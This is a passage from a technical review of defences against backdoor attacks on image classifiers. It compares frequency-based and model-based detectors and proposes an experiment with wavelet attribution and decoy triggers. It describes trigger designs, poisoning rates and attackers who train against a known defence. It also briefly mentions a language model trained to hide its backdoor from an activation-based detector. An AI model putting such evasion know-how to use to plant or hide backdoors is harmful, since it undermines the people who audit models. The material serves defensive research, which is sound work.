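1. It applies a Fourier transform to the image, which gives every wave a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). It then calculates the gradient of the highest class score with respect to each magnitude.
2. It marks the 5,000 frequencies with the largest gradients and discards the gradient values themselves.
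3. It adds up the marks over regions 12 frequencies wide, which turns the map into a coarse grid of counts.
4. It compares these counts with the average for 32 clean images, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to rearrange one set of counts into the other, so moving ten marks by three cells costs 30.
5. It measures the same distance for another 128 clean images, fits a Gaussian curve to the results and calculates how likely each distance is under that curve. It flags a new image if its log-likelihood is more than α standard deviations from the clean average, with α = 1 in the main experiments.

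FREAK measures frequency sensitivity, not attribution, because it doesn't multiply the gradient by the amount of each frequency in the image. It most resembles the plain form of WAM, but uses Fourier magnitudes instead of wavelet coefficients.

If clean distances followed a Gaussian curve, a threshold with α set to 1 would flag about 12% of clean images, but Hammoud and colleagues report between 1.39% and 5.31%. A few clean images with extreme distances could explain the lower rate, since they would inflate the standard deviation and make the threshold more lenient.

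### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, with 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images. The CYO attack, from *Check Your Other Door!*, targets the frequencies where a clean model makes the most errors.

| Attack | Designed in the frequency domain | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Yes | 100% | 1.39% |
| CYO | Yes | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| BadNets | No | 96.60% | 2.73% |
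| FIBA | Yes | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| SIG | No | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | No | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet | No | 2.34% | 1.95% |

FREAK did well on all three frequency-domain attacks, FTrojan, CYO and FIBA. FIBA was the hardest to detect even though its changes were the most visible, with a PSNR of 24.0 dB for its poisoned images compared with 49.5 dB for CYO's. Hammoud and colleagues point out that FIBA changes low frequencies, which a clean network also uses. When they raised α to 4, FREAK still caught every FTrojan image but only 65% of the FIBA ones.

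FREAK flagged poisoned images about as often as clean ones on WaNet, and it did little better on Blend. The FREAK paper doesn't explain either failure or report the attack success rate for BadNets, SIG, Blend or WaNet. If the model never learned a backdoor, FREAK would have had nothing to find. WaNet can work on images of this kind. Tajalli and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 97.2% with it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 61.0% at 0.3%.

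The FREAK paper gives the poisoning rate as 5% in the general set-up but 10% in the section on frequency attacks, so it is unclear which rate the experiments used. The difference probably matters little for those attacks, because their settings were chosen to give an ASR above 95%.

The results for the three frequency attacks held up on ResNet34, a larger network, with somewhat more false positives. The main table may still show better results than are typical. With α at 1, the false positive rate for FTrojan on ResNet18 was between 2.3% and 4.3% in every other setting tested, compared with 1.39% in the main table.

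When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 incoming images carry the CYO trigger. FREAK would flag 99 of them, along with about 154 clean images.

### Why FREAK caught the stripes

Hammoud and colleagues suggest that FREAK detects SIG because SIG's sinusoidal pattern is high-frequency. They don't state how many cycles their pattern had, but the standard six cycles across a 224-pixel image fall in wavelet level 5. A pattern in the level 1 band would need more than 56 cycles.

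FREAK could hardly have distinguished six cycles as a separate frequency. Its counting regions are 12 frequencies wide, so a mark at six cycles usually falls in the same region as marks for the photograph's coarse shapes. Unless the stripes were much finer, something else must explain FREAK's result. The active backdoor may change the model's gradient at many frequencies, including some that the trigger doesn't contain. In that case, FREAK's map would show that something was wrong with the image but not which frequencies held the trigger.

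### Is it the model or the image?

The gradient with respect to a magnitude depends on the image as well as the model. In a row of N pixels, a wave with magnitude A, u cycles and phase φ contributes c · A · cos(2πui/N + φ) to pixel i, where c is a constant. If gᵢ is the gradient for that pixel, the chain rule gives

∂F/∂A = c · Σᵢ gᵢ · cos(2πui/N + φ)

If the pixel gradient is a wave with the same frequency and a phase of ψ, the sum is proportional to cos(φ − ψ). It is largest when the image's wave lines up with the gradient and zero when the two are 90° apart, even though the model responds just as strongly to that frequency in both cases.

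A trigger that changes the phases in an image can therefore change FREAK's map even if the model ignores the trigger. Running triggered images through a clean model would test for this, but the published maps show backdoored models on both clean and triggered images, and a clean model only on clean images.

Another problem is that FREAK uses the score of the predicted class, which is the target class for every successful poisoned image but any of 1,000 classes for the clean ones. If the target class has an unusual frequency profile, FREAK would flag clean images of that class too. This would barely raise the false positive rate, because those images make up only about one in a thousand clean images. FREAK's failures on Blend and WaNet are evidence against this being the main explanation for its successes, since those attacks also send images to a single class.

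### A trigger at a single frequency

FREAK's counting step could be weak against a trigger like the one in *Checkerboard* (2026). On CIFAR-10, this trigger adds 10 brightness levels to alternate pixels and subtracts 10 from the rest, like the one-pixel checkerboard in the earlier Haar examples. With 20 poisoned images among 50,000, the attack reached an ASR of 95.72%.

Ignoring clipping, all of the trigger's energy is at a single Fourier frequency in each colour channel. FREAK counts each mark equally, so the gradient at that frequency adds at most one mark per channel, regardless of its size. The map would look unusual only if the backdoor also changed the gradient at other frequencies. In the Haar transform, the same trigger occupies all 256 level 1 HH coefficients in each channel, and wavelet attribution would also keep the size of each score.

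FREAK would also need new settings for images this small, because its ImageNet configuration marks 5,000 Fourier components and a 32×32 colour image has only 3,072.

### A detector that never consults the model

Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise poisoned images from their cosine coefficients alone. The training set contained clean images and copies altered by adding white or coloured rectangles, random noise, shadows, or a faint second image. None of the test triggers appeared in the training set, though the random white rectangles resemble the BadNets square.

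The headline result is an average detection rate of 98.5% over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. That figure covers only poisoned images. Since half of each test set was clean, the false positive rate can be worked out from the overall accuracy, and for BadNets it varies enormously:

| Training images | Test images | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| PubFig faces | PubFig faces | 96.9% | 1.5% |
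| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 92.6% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 99.6% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then 100 clean signs | German traffic signs | 96.0% | 17.1% |
| German traffic signs | Chinese traffic signs | 86.8% | 70.9% |

On a new dataset, the detector still found triggers but also flagged most of the clean images. It had evidently learned what a normal spectrum looks like for only one kind of picture. Fine-tuning on 100 clean signs and altered copies of them reduced false alarms but also cut the detection rate for Blend from 96% to 46%.

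The test triggers also influenced the choice of network. On CIFAR-10, a detector with five convolutional layers found 77% of BadNets images, and one with six found 91%. Zeng and colleagues chose six layers because that was the smallest network that worked on every attack they were evaluating, but a defender facing an unknown trigger could not choose a detector this way.

### The same detector on pixels

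As a control, Zeng and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on ordinary pixels. On CIFAR-10, it detected only 1.4% of BadNets images, while the detector trained on cosine coefficients caught 90.5%. For a large watermark, the rates were 72.2% with pixels and 99.99% with cosine coefficients.

One version of the detector took cosine coefficients as input and the other took pixels. The cosine transform is invertible, so both versions had the same information. On the PubFig faces, the detector was a single linear layer. A weighted sum of cosine coefficients is also a weighted sum of pixels, so the two versions could have learned exactly the same rule there. But accuracy for the watermark was 99.3% with cosine coefficients and 52.6% with pixels, where guessing would give 50%.

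The gap must come from how the detectors learned, or from some nonlinear step that the paper doesn't describe. The training algorithm, Adam, adjusts its step size separately for each input, which helps more when the useful evidence is in small, high-frequency coefficients than when it is spread over thousands of pixels. The gap is good evidence that a change of basis can make a trigger easier to find without adding information, but this evidence concerns the image's own coefficients, not attributions.

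### Smooth triggers

The smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues designed to avoid high frequencies weakened their detector. On traffic signs, the detector flagged 55.31% of images with that trigger, which reduced the attack success rate from 97.86% to 40.97%. After they fine-tuned the detector on the same trigger, it flagged 85.53% and the success rate fell to 13.27%, but a defender would not normally have the trigger to train on.

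Their CIFAR-10 results are more useful in practice. A detector fine-tuned on the optimised smooth trigger also caught, on average, 89.37% of images with other, unseen low-pass-filtered triggers. Fine-tuning on one of those simpler triggers did not generalise. A defender could generate an optimised trigger without knowing the attacker's.

### Tests by other teams

Two later papers tested this detector as a baseline for their own methods. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

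*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the frequency-based detector with TeCo, a method that does query the model. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image, such as blur and noise, at up to five strengths. For each kind, it records how strong the corruption must be to change the predicted label. These strengths tend to be similar for clean images but vary more for poisoned ones, so TeCo uses their spread as its score.

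| Attack and dataset | Spectrum detector | TeCo |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.911 |
| BadNets, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.710 | 0.987 |
| BadNets, 200 ImageNet classes | 0.526 | 0.974 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| Blend, 200 ImageNet classes | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Smooth trigger, CIFAR-10 | 0.886 | 0.939 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
| WaNet, 200 ImageNet classes | 0.484 | 0.987 |

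The smooth trigger was easier to detect than its design would suggest. Across four datasets and two types of network, the spectrum detector's AUROC for it ranged from 0.834 to 0.964. Liu and colleagues attribute this to using an adjustable threshold instead of the detector's own yes-or-no decision. The trigger therefore leaves a trace in the spectrum, but a defender would still have to find a suitable threshold. The detector's scores for WaNet were close to chance on most datasets.

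*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of only 0.731 for a frequency-based detector over 12 types of attack on CIFAR-10, but the result is less damning than it looks. For seven of the types, the detector stopped practically every attack that would have succeeded, yet its AUROC was almost exactly 0.75. A yes-or-no detector gets that score if it catches every poisoned image and flags half of the clean ones. This detector can't have been flagging half of ordinary clean images, because it lowered accuracy on those by only about three percentage points. Xie and colleagues calculated the AUROC on images with added noise, which the detector had been trained to treat as a sign of poisoning.

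SIG and WaNet were real failures. The detector reduced SIG's success rate from 82.7% to 43.5% and WaNet's from 93.7% to only 86.5%.

### What Fourier magnitudes discard

The magnitudes show how much of each frequency an image contains, but not where it occurs. Cyclically shifting an image to the right changes every phase and leaves every magnitude the same. A map of wavelet coefficients can show that one corner has unusual fine detail.

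*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) presents an attack whose trigger lies almost entirely in where an image loses detail. Compression normally spreads this loss evenly, but the attacker gives more data to the white squares of a checkerboard than to the black ones, so poisoned images keep more fine detail in the white squares.

The researchers trained a linear detector on the logarithms of the Fourier magnitudes and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean images it correctly passed. Random guessing scores 50%.

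| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 checkerboard | 2×2 checkerboard | 86.9% |
| 8×8 checkerboard | 8×8 checkerboard | 71.0% |
| FTrojan, preserved through compression | The same attack | 58.7% |
| 8×8 checkerboard | 2×2 checkerboard | 60.5% |
| 8×8 checkerboard | FTrojan, preserved through compression | 52.5% |

A detector trained on the same attack it was tested on found the coarse pattern fairly well but had more trouble with the finer one, and training on one attack helped little in detecting another. Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the attack can resist other frequency detectors. The low figure for FTrojan contrasts with FREAK's 100%, but the images behind the low figure had been compressed, and the detector used on them was much simpler than FREAK.

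Knowing where the fine detail is would help detect the 2×2 pattern. Suppose a clean image has 4 units of level 1 wavelet energy in each quadrant, while a poisoned one might have 7 in the top left and bottom right and 1 in each of the others. Both images have 16 units in total, but the energies by quadrant reveal the trigger. Individual Fourier magnitudes would also change somewhat, which may be what the linear detector picked up. Li and colleagues compared the spectra of the four regions separately and found the difference.

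The cosine transform's lack of localization may also explain why the cosine detector's performance on BadNets collapsed as images got larger. An orthonormal cosine transform spreads a small patch's energy over 1,024 coefficients per channel in a 32×32 image and over 50,176 in a 224×224 one. If the patch stays the same size in pixels, its average energy per coefficient falls by a factor of 49, while the fine Haar coefficients around it have the same magnitude in both images. The detector's good result on the 224-pixel PubFig faces suggests that patch size matters as well.

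Position alone is unlikely to be enough for WaNet. A warp that moves neighbouring pixels by nearly the same amount resembles a small shift, so it has little effect on local magnitudes. Wavelet coefficients do change when an edge moves, but a defender without the clean image can't tell that it has moved. For FTrojan, wavelets would be worse than a Fourier or cosine transform, which isolates the trigger's two frequencies much more sharply.

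### Removing the frequencies that FREAK finds

Finding that a model is sensitive to certain frequencies doesn't prove that the backdoor depends on them. Hammoud and colleagues came closer to testing this on CIFAR-10. They deleted the most sensitive frequencies from each image, used a neural network to fill in the missing magnitudes, and classified the result. They also tried ordinary filters. These are the attack success rates:

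| Treatment | FTrojan | CYO | FIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 7.1% | 7.1% | 71.4% |
| High-pass filter | 85.7% | 64.3% | 14.3% |
| Fill-in network, nothing deleted | 100% | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Fill-in network, top 25% deleted | 0.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |

The filtering results match the design of the attacks. FIBA mostly survives when only low frequencies remain, and FTrojan when only high frequencies remain. But filtering left clean accuracy below 40%, and the success rates after filtering are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that the test used very few images, perhaps only 14.

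Deleting the frequencies that FREAK picked out worked much better, and clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 94%. The fill-in network alone left most attacks working, so the improvement came from the deletion. However, the experiment didn't include a run that deleted a random quarter of the frequencies, so it doesn't show how much FREAK's ranking contributed. The approach also failed to scale, with much worse results on ImageNet.

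### Searching for a trigger by frequency

All these detectors need a suspicious image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a scanner called FreeB that can search a model without one. It adapts the mask formula from *Neural Cleanse* to the Fourier transform:

x′ = D⁻¹((1 − m) · D(x) + m · t)

Here D is the Fourier transform, m is a mask over frequencies and t is a pattern of Fourier coefficients. The scanner searches for m and t much as *Neural Cleanse* does, but penalises the size of the change in the frequency domain.

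This kind of search suits a trigger made of a few frequencies, because the mask then needs only a few entries. It is poorly suited to a small patch, since even one bright pixel affects every Fourier coefficient. Replacing D with a wavelet transform would allow compact masks for some patches and for patterns confined to one area and scale. That would be a natural way to use wavelets to find backdoors, though it would be a trigger search rather than an attribution method.

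A successful search also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. The same work includes a search for naturally occurring backdoors in normally trained models, where a pattern that nobody planted can change the label.

### What consulting the model adds

Comparing FREAK with the spectrum detector suggests that the gradient helps with some triggers and hurts with others. On ImageNet, FREAK caught 96.60% of BadNets images, while the spectrum detector performed close to chance on BadNets in tests by Liu and colleagues. FREAK caught only 9.11% of Blend images, while the spectrum detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on Blend. Neither worked on WaNet. The teams used different models, numbers of classes and probably trigger settings, and nobody seems to have run both detectors on the same images.

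In principle, the gradient should help most with harmless irregularities. A noisy photograph and a poisoned one can have equally strange spectra, and a detector that uses only the image cannot determine that the classifier ignores the noise. Attribution could make that distinction. In the *BaDExpert* tests, the spectrum detector apparently flagged half of the noisy clean images. Attribution could prove useful on those images, but no one has tried FREAK or wavelet attribution on them.

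When a trigger barely alters the image, much of the evidence may be inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet and BppAttack leave small traces in the image but mixed to large traces in the network's parameters. They did not measure frequency.

Attribution is only one way to get at that evidence, and other methods are also strong at flagging images. TeCo, which needs only predicted labels, scored 0.915 on WaNet with CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues' method does better still. They fine-tune a copy of the model on mislabelled clean images until it can no longer do the ordinary task but keeps the backdoor, then flag images for which the copy still predicts the same label as the original. A second copy, fine-tuned on correct labels, refines the score. The average AUROC across the 12 attacks they tested was 0.990, with 0.998 on SIG and 0.997 on WaNet.

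Neither method shows what the trigger looks like or which part of the image contains it. Wavelet attribution would therefore be most useful for helping a defender find the pattern responsible after one of them has flagged an image.

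## An experiment that would test the claim

Nobody has run the study proposed here. The claim needs to be narrower to be testable. When a diffuse trigger changes a prediction, wavelet Integrated Gradients (IG) should identify the subband that the model relies on, and an analyst should not be able to identify that subband from an ordinary pixel map or from the image alone.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same basic method in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted patch triggers in two ImageNet classifiers and checked whether 16 attribution methods highlighted them. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat an edge detector that ignores the model. Five other methods, not including IG, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

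The scoring may have underrated IG because it measured the correlation between the map and the trigger's outline. A map that alternated between positive and negative values inside the patch would score near zero even if it located the patch exactly. Casper and colleagues also planted triggers that restyle the whole image, for example with the texture of elephant skin, but left them out of the attribution test.

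### Gaps in earlier evaluations

In the 2025 review *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running time. Most of the triggers were visible patches.

Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments on published defences with their default settings. *BaDExpert* had an average AUROC of 0.990 in its own paper, but in these experiments it left the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-100 between 67% and 99%, depending on the poisoning rate. Default settings may understate what a defence can do, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge, but a wavelet result from a single dataset would still deserve caution. When they repeated one attack ten times, the ASR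 after defence varied widely for more than half of the defences, so the wavelet experiment would need more than one run per setting.

The October 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues shows why the choice of triggers matters. They measured the traces that ten attacks left in the image, in the network's internal features and in its parameters, using four datasets and three network designs. Measures of change to the image agreed fairly well with each other (average rank correlation 0.69). Their correlation with the parameter measures was −0.28, so attacks that barely change the image tend, if anything, to leave larger traces in the parameters. No attack had the smallest trace in all three places. A test that used only the least visible triggers would therefore favour methods that examine the model's internals.

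Results from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. When Tajalli and colleagues ranked attacks by their traces in internal features, the rankings for two convolutional networks had a Kendall correlation of 0.73, but the correlation between ResNet18 and a small vision transformer was 0.35. Some backdoors hardly worked on the transformer. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's attack success rate was 98.5% on ResNet18 and 22.1% on the transformer, and BppAttack's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%.

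### Models and triggers

The study would use the same photographs from 200 ImageNet classes at two sizes, 64 and 224 pixels, to separate the effect of resolution from that of the dataset. The networks would be a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer. For each combination of trigger, size and network, researchers would train five models from different random starting points. They would poison 5% of the training images, one of the two most common rates in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

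The five triggers make different predictions about where the Haar transform should find their energy:

| Trigger | Largest share at 64 pixels | Largest share at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square, 9% of image width, random position | Depends on position | Depends on position |
| Photograph blended at 10% | Coarse levels | Coarse levels |
| WaNet warp | Depends on the image's edges | Depends on the image's edges |
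| Six vertical stripes (SIG) | Level 3 HL | Level 5 HL |
| One-pixel checkerboard | Level 1 HH | Level 1 HH |

The stripes and the checkerboard give the clearest test. As the image gets larger, a method that detects scale should shift its attribution for the stripes from level 3 to level 5 and keep its attribution for the checkerboard at level 1. A checkerboard that adds and subtracts 8 brightness levels has the same energy, measured as mean squared change, as stripes with an amplitude of 11.3.

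Some models will probably fail to learn their backdoor, so the analysis should report any with an ASR below 80% separately. Tajalli and colleagues removed 25 of their 76 configurations with this cut-off.

### A decoy with the same energy

With a single trigger, a method could name the right subband just by measuring the trigger's energy. A decoy would test whether attribution adds anything. Researchers would train extra models on both the checkerboard and the stripes, with only the checkerboard activating the backdoor:

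1. Half of the poisoned images carry the checkerboard alone and half carry both patterns. All of them get the target label.
2. An equal number of other images carry the stripes alone and keep their correct labels.

The stripes then do not help the model predict the label. Casper and colleagues used a similar technique to make a trigger work only on one class of images, by adding it to images of other classes without changing their labels. Before using a model, researchers would confirm that the stripes alone do not activate the backdoor.

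At test time, every image contains both patterns with equal energy, and each method must identify which one caused the prediction. In a second set of models, the stripes are the trigger and the checkerboard is the decoy. A method that always selects the finer pattern would score 100% on one set and 0% on the other, averaging 50%, the same as guessing.

### Methods to compare

The experiment would mainly compare Grad-CAM, pixel IG, wavelet IG, the FREAK detector, and Zeng and colleagues' spectrum detector, which does not use the model. Wavelet IG would follow the integrated form of Kasmi and colleagues' method, with the same grey baseline as pixel IG.

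Another entry would compute the signed pixel gradients and then convert them to wavelets. By the gradient identity, the results should match the direct wavelet gradients to within rounding error, so any larger mismatch would indicate a software error.

The experiment should therefore compare different presentations of the same gradients. It should show pixel IG both as analysts usually see it, with one absolute value per pixel, and with its signs intact. Researchers would apply the wavelet transform to either finished map to get a subband. The comparison should also include Fourier IG, which suits the stripes and the checkerboard because each is a single wave.

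The study could turn attributions into a detector by borrowing from MISA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how MISA calculates attributions for an incoming image and passes them to a one-class classifier, which learns from clean images alone and flags anything that looks different. Using the same kind of classifier for every attribution method would keep differences between classifiers from determining the result.

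### Detection when attacks are rare

FREAK flagged 100% of the images poisoned by FTrojan and 1.39% of the clean ones. Hammoud and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of each, and in that mixture 98.6% of its alarms would be correct. If only one image in 1,000 were poisoned, then out of 100,000 images FREAK would flag all 100 poisoned ones and about 1,389 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 100 of those 1,489 alarms, or 6.7%, would be correct.

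The table shows the share of correct alarms for a detector that catches every poisoned image:

| FPR | 1 in 100 poisoned | 1 in 1,000 poisoned | 1 in 10,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39% | 42.1% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 91.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.9% | 50.0% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reports that most machine-learning detectors in that field still raise false alarms on about one in 100 clean cases, with rare exceptions near one in 1,000.

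A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every poisoned image at a low false positive rate (FPR). If every poisoned image scores higher than 95% of clean images but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector detects none of them at an FPR of 1%. The study should therefore report the true positive rate at FPRs of 1% and 0.1% alongside AUROC.

Researchers also have to set the threshold without looking at the test images. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists tuning a threshold on test data among ten common pitfalls, and reports at least three of the ten in each of the 30 security papers it reviews. The 200 classes have 10,000 validation images, and holding back 100 training images per class would provide 20,000 more. If the threshold is set on 10,000 clean images and tested on 20,000, an FPR of 0.1% means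 about 20 false alarms. Chance could move that count to anywhere between about 12 and 31, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. FREAK's usual 128 calibration images are far too few to check a rate this low.

### Finding the subband and removing it

Five levels of the Haar transform give 16 subbands at either image size, so a random guess would pick the correct subband 6.25% of the time. The correct subband could be the one with the most trigger energy or the one the model relies on most, and the study should score both. To find the one the model relies on most, the researchers can use the clean image to remove one subband of the trigger at a time and measure the ASR again.

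For example, the stripes on a 64-pixel image have about 54% of their energy in level 3 and 28% in level 2. If removing the level 3 part cut the attack success rate from 98% to 40%, and removing the level 2 part cut it only to 97%, the backdoor would rely mainly on level 3. Researchers should also test each part alone, because a backdoor that can use either part would still work if only one were removed.

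The next test replaces the coefficients or pixels that each method ranks highest with values from the clean image. The trigger's pattern alone can favour one method in this comparison, regardless of the model. The checkerboard occupies a quarter of the wavelet coefficients, so restoring that quarter removes it completely, whereas restoring a quarter of the pixels removes only a quarter of its energy, however good the ranking. A small square favours pixels instead.

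Each ranking should therefore be compared with two others in its own basis. One would be random. The other, a stricter test, would rank coefficients without using the model, by how unusual their sizes are compared with clean images. If wavelet IG reduces the ASR no more than this second ranking does, the attribution has added nothing.

A defender has no clean copy of the image to restore from, so a separate run should set the top coefficients to their average values in clean photographs. It should also report accuracy on clean images after the same treatment, because a method could otherwise appear to disable the backdoor by making every image unrecognisable.

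### Controls

The most important control is to show triggered images to a clean model, because a trigger's pixels can change the scores even without a backdoor. The maps of Hammoud and colleagues lack this control. Tajalli and colleagues handle a similar problem by dividing a backdoored model's internal response to the trigger by a clean model's response to the same trigger. The same ratio would work for subband scores. If the trigger raises a score by 20 in the backdoored model and by 18 in the clean one, the ratio is only 1.1, and most of the rise is not due to the backdoor.

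*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two tests that provide a second check. One replaces a model's weights with random ones, and the other trains a model on shuffled labels. If the maps barely change, they cannot explain what the model learned. For backdoors, the label test could use a model trained on triggered images with their correct labels. Its training data would contain the trigger but would not link it to the target class.

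Subband scores also need adjusting for the number of coefficients in each subband. Researchers could compare each subband's score with its average and spread over clean images that the model assigns to the same class as the test image. Using the same class prevents a method from succeeding just because the target class has an unusual frequency profile.

After confirming that they produce different coefficients, the study should repeat the analysis with Haar, two Daubechies wavelets and a biorthogonal wavelet. It should also shift the triggered images by one pixel in each direction and check that the backdoor still works. The checkerboard should stay in level 1 HH after a shift, so if a method no longer detects it, the method probably depends on the exact position of the grid.

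The results should show the average and the spread over the five models in each setting, because images from the same model are not independent tests of a method.

### A strong rival that ignores frequency

Wavelet attribution would also have to compete with the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026), which tests whether trusted images can explain a model's behaviour on a new one. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records the loss on each image after every change. For a new image, it treats the model's own prediction as the correct label. Clean images rely on shared features, so their losses tend to rise and fall together, but a triggered image relies on something else.

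Suppose the loss on a trusted image is 1, 2 and 3 after three changes. If the same changes give losses of 2, 4 and 6 on a clean test image, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1. If they give 2, 1 and 2 on a triggered image, its correlation with the trusted image is 0. The detector averages these correlations over many trusted images and treats a low average as suspicious.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on 25 combinations of attack and dataset, using a measure called the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

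DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2

An increase counts as a fall of zero, so doing nothing scores 0.5. The best version that processes images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.946 on Blend, 0.922 on SIG and 0.908 on WaNet, all diffuse triggers.

These scores are a poor guide to how well a detector works when attacks are rare. A detector that reduced the ASR from 100% to zero but rejected 10% of clean images would have a DER of about 0.95. With one poisoned image in 1,000, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Keenan and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to maximise its DER on the test images, which makes the comparison fair but overstates how well the detectors would work in practice. They ran all their image tests on one type of convolutional network, so the proposed transformer would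 be a new test for this detector too.

The running time is manageable. With the main settings, the detector took about 120 milliseconds per image on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 64 for TeCo. At that speed, the 20,000 clean test images would take 40 minutes per model, though 224-pixel images would take longer. The detector also needs few trusted images, since a version of it had an AUROC of 0.988 in one test with only 50.

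Functional attribution gives a suspicion score but does not show the trigger, so the two approaches could work together. If one detector has a false positive rate of 1.39%, the other has a rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, both would flag only 0.0139% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 is poisoned and both detectors catch every attack, 88% of the images flagged by both would be poisoned. But an unusual clean image might well be flagged by both, so the study should count how often this happens.

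### An attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who can only supply training data could choose a trigger whose energy is spread over the subbands in the same proportions as an ordinary photograph's. The blended photograph comes close to this. A stronger attacker, who controls training, could penalize the model when the subband scores of a triggered image differ from those of clean images. The study should include both attackers and let the second train against the exact wavelet and baseline that the defender uses.

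The second attacker could move IG scores from the trigger to the object in the photograph. The removal test would reveal this, because removing the subband that contains the trigger would still disable the backdoor even though wavelet IG gave that subband a low score.

Functional attribution also needs to be tested against an attack designed to defeat it, which Keenan and colleagues did not report. They report a perfect AUROC on a language model trained to hide its backdoor, but that training targeted a different kind of detector, one that inspects internal activations.

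### Results for and against the claim

Researchers should set the pass criteria before training any models. For the decoy test, a reasonable standard would be that wavelet IG identifies the real trigger in at least 80% of images, averaged over the two sets of models, for both networks and both image sizes. Ordinary pixel maps should do clearly worse, and the result should hold with a different wavelet and after a one-pixel shift. To support the broader claim, wavelet IG would also have to find the relevant subbands of the blended and warped triggers.

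Several results would count against it:

- The finished pixel map identifies the real trigger as often as wavelet IG does.
- A clean model gives the triggered subband a similar score.
- Wavelet IG cannot distinguish the trigger from an equally strong decoy.
- Removing the top-ranked coefficients reduces the ASR no more than removing unusually large ones.

Other outcomes would narrow the claim. If Fourier IG did just as well, the benefit would come from using frequencies, not from wavelets in particular. If wavelet IG found the right subband but caught no more poisoned images at an FPR of 0.1% than the spectrum detector or functional attribution, it would be useful for examining images that another detector had already flagged, but not for screening. If it worked on the stripes and the checkerboard but not on the warp, the claim would be limited to triggers that add a fixed pattern.
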